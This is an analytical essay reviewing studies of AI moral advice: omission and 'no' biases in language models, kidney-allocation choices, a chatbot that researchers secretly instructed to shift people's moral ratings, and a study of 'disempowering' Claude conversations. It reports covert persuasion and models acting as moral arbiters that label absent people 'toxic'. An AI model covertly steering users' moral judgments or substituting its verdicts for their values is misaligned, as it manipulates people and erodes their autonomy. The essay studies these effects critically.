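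A second study, with 474 people, gave the same result and also found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas. The models again showed both tendencies and the human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

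The tendency to answer "no" is a fault on almost any moral view. Suppose Helen asks a model whether she should report a colleague and gets the answer "no". If she had asked whether she should keep quiet about him, she would also have got "no". Both questions are about the same choice, so the two answers contradict each other.

The leaning towards inaction is different. Psychologists call it *omission bias*, but calling it a bias rejects the action principle, which holds that harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act. A critic who judges acts by their outcomes will say that the models have exaggerated a human error, while a strict believer in duties could say that the models come closer to the truth than most people do. The experiments show that the models and people differ, but they cannot show which is right.

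Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to measure omission bias without favoring either kind of outcome. They rewrote each dilemma in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. For example, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies suffering in the road. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and you are asked whether you will have him do it. In the other, he will kill it unless you stop him, and you are asked whether you will. Someone who wants the deer put out of its misery should answer yes and then no, while someone who wants it left alone should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other, and the researchers count this as omission bias.

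They tested eight models, mostly small or a few years old, on 218 such pairs. In the table, 8B means eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Does nothing both times | Acts both times | Reaches the same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
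| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less likely to do nothing both times. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate of omission bias but often acts both times, so its answers depend on the starting situation nearly twice as often as those of the largest Llama. The figures overstate how often these models would behave this way on dilemmas in general, because the researchers kept only the cases on which a panel of AI personas, each told to reason from one ethical theory, firmly disagreed. On random draws from the full set of 657 cases, the models did nothing both times in about 17% of cases on average, compared with 30% on the chosen ones.

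As Lee and colleagues write, their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior, but it does assume that what will happen if you do nothing makes no moral difference. In one of their examples, this assumption is hard to dispute. A model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation if it isn't. Hardly anyone thinks that scheduling an operation changes whether the patient needs it. In the deer case, Helen might believe that she shouldn't order a killing but has no duty to prevent one that her friend has decided on. She could then answer no to both questions without contradicting her beliefs. As with the trolley cases, whether her answers involve a slip depends on whether she accepts the premise that the two situations are morally alike.

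The researchers also tried four ways of prompting the models to do better. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, reduced the rate of doing nothing twice and made answers more consistent overall, though it also led some models to act both times. The other two methods made the problem worse. In one, the model gave a tentative answer and then imagined the same situation with the default reversed. This is similar to showing people the conflict between two cases, which tends to make them more consistent. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has already given an answer rationalizes it. If so, an AI judge should consider both versions before answering either.

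### Choosing between patients without hesitating

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the choices that people had made in three earlier studies. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the kidney cases, one of the two patients gets the kidney whatever the model answers, so neither option is inaction.

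When two patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models usually chose the same patient as most people did. They matched people less reliably when the patients differed only in their number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models differed more from people when the considerations conflicted. People usually put age before drinking habits but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a serious illness. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. In cases that had divided people in earlier research, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to waiting time.

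This disagreement, which Dickerson and colleagues call misalignment with human values, isn't evidence of a slip on either side. If Helen thinks waiting time matters most, accepting a model's ranking of patients by years gained would mean revising her values, though she might learn something from the disagreement.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for the case, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of the answers from each of eight models. Giving the same answer every time is not a fault in itself, and we would like Helen to be more consistent about her two patients. But the human variation comes largely from disagreement between people, and a user who sees only a model's single firm answer can't tell from it that people disagree.

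When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Penn State's account of the study, Hosseini suggests that people may flip the coin because they don't want to accept agency. If he is right, some human indecision comes from a wish to avoid responsibility, and a model that lacks it isn't missing a moral insight. People also hesitate because they find the patients evenly matched, and then a confident answer hides how close the case is. Models lean towards inaction in one kind of dilemma and almost never decline to choose in another. A habit of giving short, definite answers could explain both, since "no" is as definite as "Patient A".

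Training can change this behavior, but only roughly. The team trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% correctly, up from 58%. When the training included coin flips, the models flipped a coin much more often, but over 60% of those flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient. This training also fits the models to the choices of a group. When the researchers instead showed models a few of one person's decisions, the models failed to recover that person's preferences, which an AI judge would need to correct Helen by her own standards.

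### What a conversation does to a verdict

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if the rating was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if the rating was 5. In the other four conversations, a second chatbot discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

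Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts for which it urged strictness rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had rated any act low enough for the chatbot to urge strictness. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. People changed their views about punishment much less consistently.

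Some of the movement would probably have happened without the chatbot, because it always pushed people towards the opposite end of the scale from their first rating, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that had started on the same side of the scale but had not come up in conversation. Right after the conversations, only the ratings of discussed acts had changed. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 also fell. So the immediate effect looks real, but it's less clear how much of the later difference the chatbot caused.

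Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because a person can realize that someone is trying to persuade her and still enjoy the conversation.

In the experiment, the chatbot came close to arguing for a premise to one group and for its opposite to another. Two people who rated the same act 4 and 6 would have heard opposite cases, and on average both kinds of argument worked. Some of the changes may still have corrected oversights. The chatbot brought up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the harm could be undone, and someone who already believed that motives matter may have forgotten to consider them. But each person heard mainly the considerations that favored moving their rating in one direction.

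Teng and colleagues could have helped to separate the two kinds of change by telling participants what the chatbot was trying to do, showing them their ratings from before and after, and asking which they stood by. They describe no such step, so the lasting change in ratings doesn't show whether people endorsed their new ratings. A person may keep a new rating without knowing why she has it.

Trust in the adviser is not endorsement either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would prefer not to take ethical advice from a computer, but feel more positively about it once they see how good it can be. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, used to love the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" and no longer reads it. A person may come to admire an adviser whether it helped her apply her principles or talked her out of them.

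Telling people that an AI influenced them also complicates the endorsement test. Dickerson and colleagues cite research by Garcia and others in which people could recognize AI-generated moral reasoning from its language and may have discounted decisions they believed an AI had made. If participants in Hong Kong had rejected their new ratings after learning about the chatbot, they might have been rejecting the arguments, the secrecy, or advice from a machine. A researcher could separate these reasons by presenting the same arguments again, openly and on both sides, and telling half of the participants that a person wrote them.

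### Helping people find their values, or replacing them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes help from distortion and applies the distinction to 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a conversation as *disempowering* a person to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, makes her value judgments inauthentic (untrue to her own values), or leads her to act against her values.

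They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade him that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts his view of the facts. It might draft a public comment that doesn't express his position, which distorts his action. Or he might know that the forest matters ecologically but come under unconscious pressure during the conversation to accept that economic needs should override protecting it. The researchers count this as a distortion of his value judgment. They would say the same if the pressure had gone the other way, so they don't need to decide whether the forest should stay.

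Correcting a factual mistake therefore counts as help, as does what the researchers call clarifying values, where the AI helps a person work out what she thinks and offers several perspectives without imposing one. They rate the risk to value judgments as mild when a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but makes the decision herself, moderate when the AI acts as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe when the user systematically hands her moral judgment over to it. An AI judge that followed rule A or B would mostly stay at the bottom of this scale, while rule D would make it an arbiter by design.

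Moral learning is harder to classify. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep guiding principles that shape a person's judgments across many situations, so someone can change their mind about one case without changing their values. But the principles themselves can improve. If someone who puts his own group first hears a good argument and begins to treat outsiders fairly, his new judgments don't fit his old values. The words "unconsciously" and "pressured" in the forest example suggest that an open argument would be acceptable, but they leave open whether his old or new values should determine if his judgment is authentic.

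Severe risks were rare. The most common were risks to people's grasp of the facts, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe risks to value judgments appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three kinds of risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When value judgments were at risk, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Claude often answered by judging an absent person's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative".

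Claude Opus 4.5 did the ratings, and more than 95% of them were within one level of a human rater's. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, mainly users who later expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". This resembles an endorsement test that people carry out on themselves. The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. They warn that people may feel regret without returning to the conversation to say so, or may never realize what has happened. Another reason to expect little regret over distorted value judgments is that someone whose values have changed will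 judge the conversation by the new ones, whereas someone who regrets a message still has the values it misrepresented.

The framework isn't neutral about morality either. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, and that an AI that substitutes its own, however well it means, risks disempowering her. An objectivist may reply that some people have terrible values and would be no worse off for losing them. The researchers partly agree, since they left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent and say that a model should not empower harmful goals. That exception is sensible, but it requires a judgment about which goals are harmful.

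Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies have long trained models partly on this kind of approval. A model that Anthropic had trained to recognize helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier ones. The researchers acknowledge that users may simply want to defer to someone. A system that learns from their approval could then learn to tell Helen which patient should get the kidney, instead of showing her the answers she gave on Monday and Thursday and asking which one she meant.
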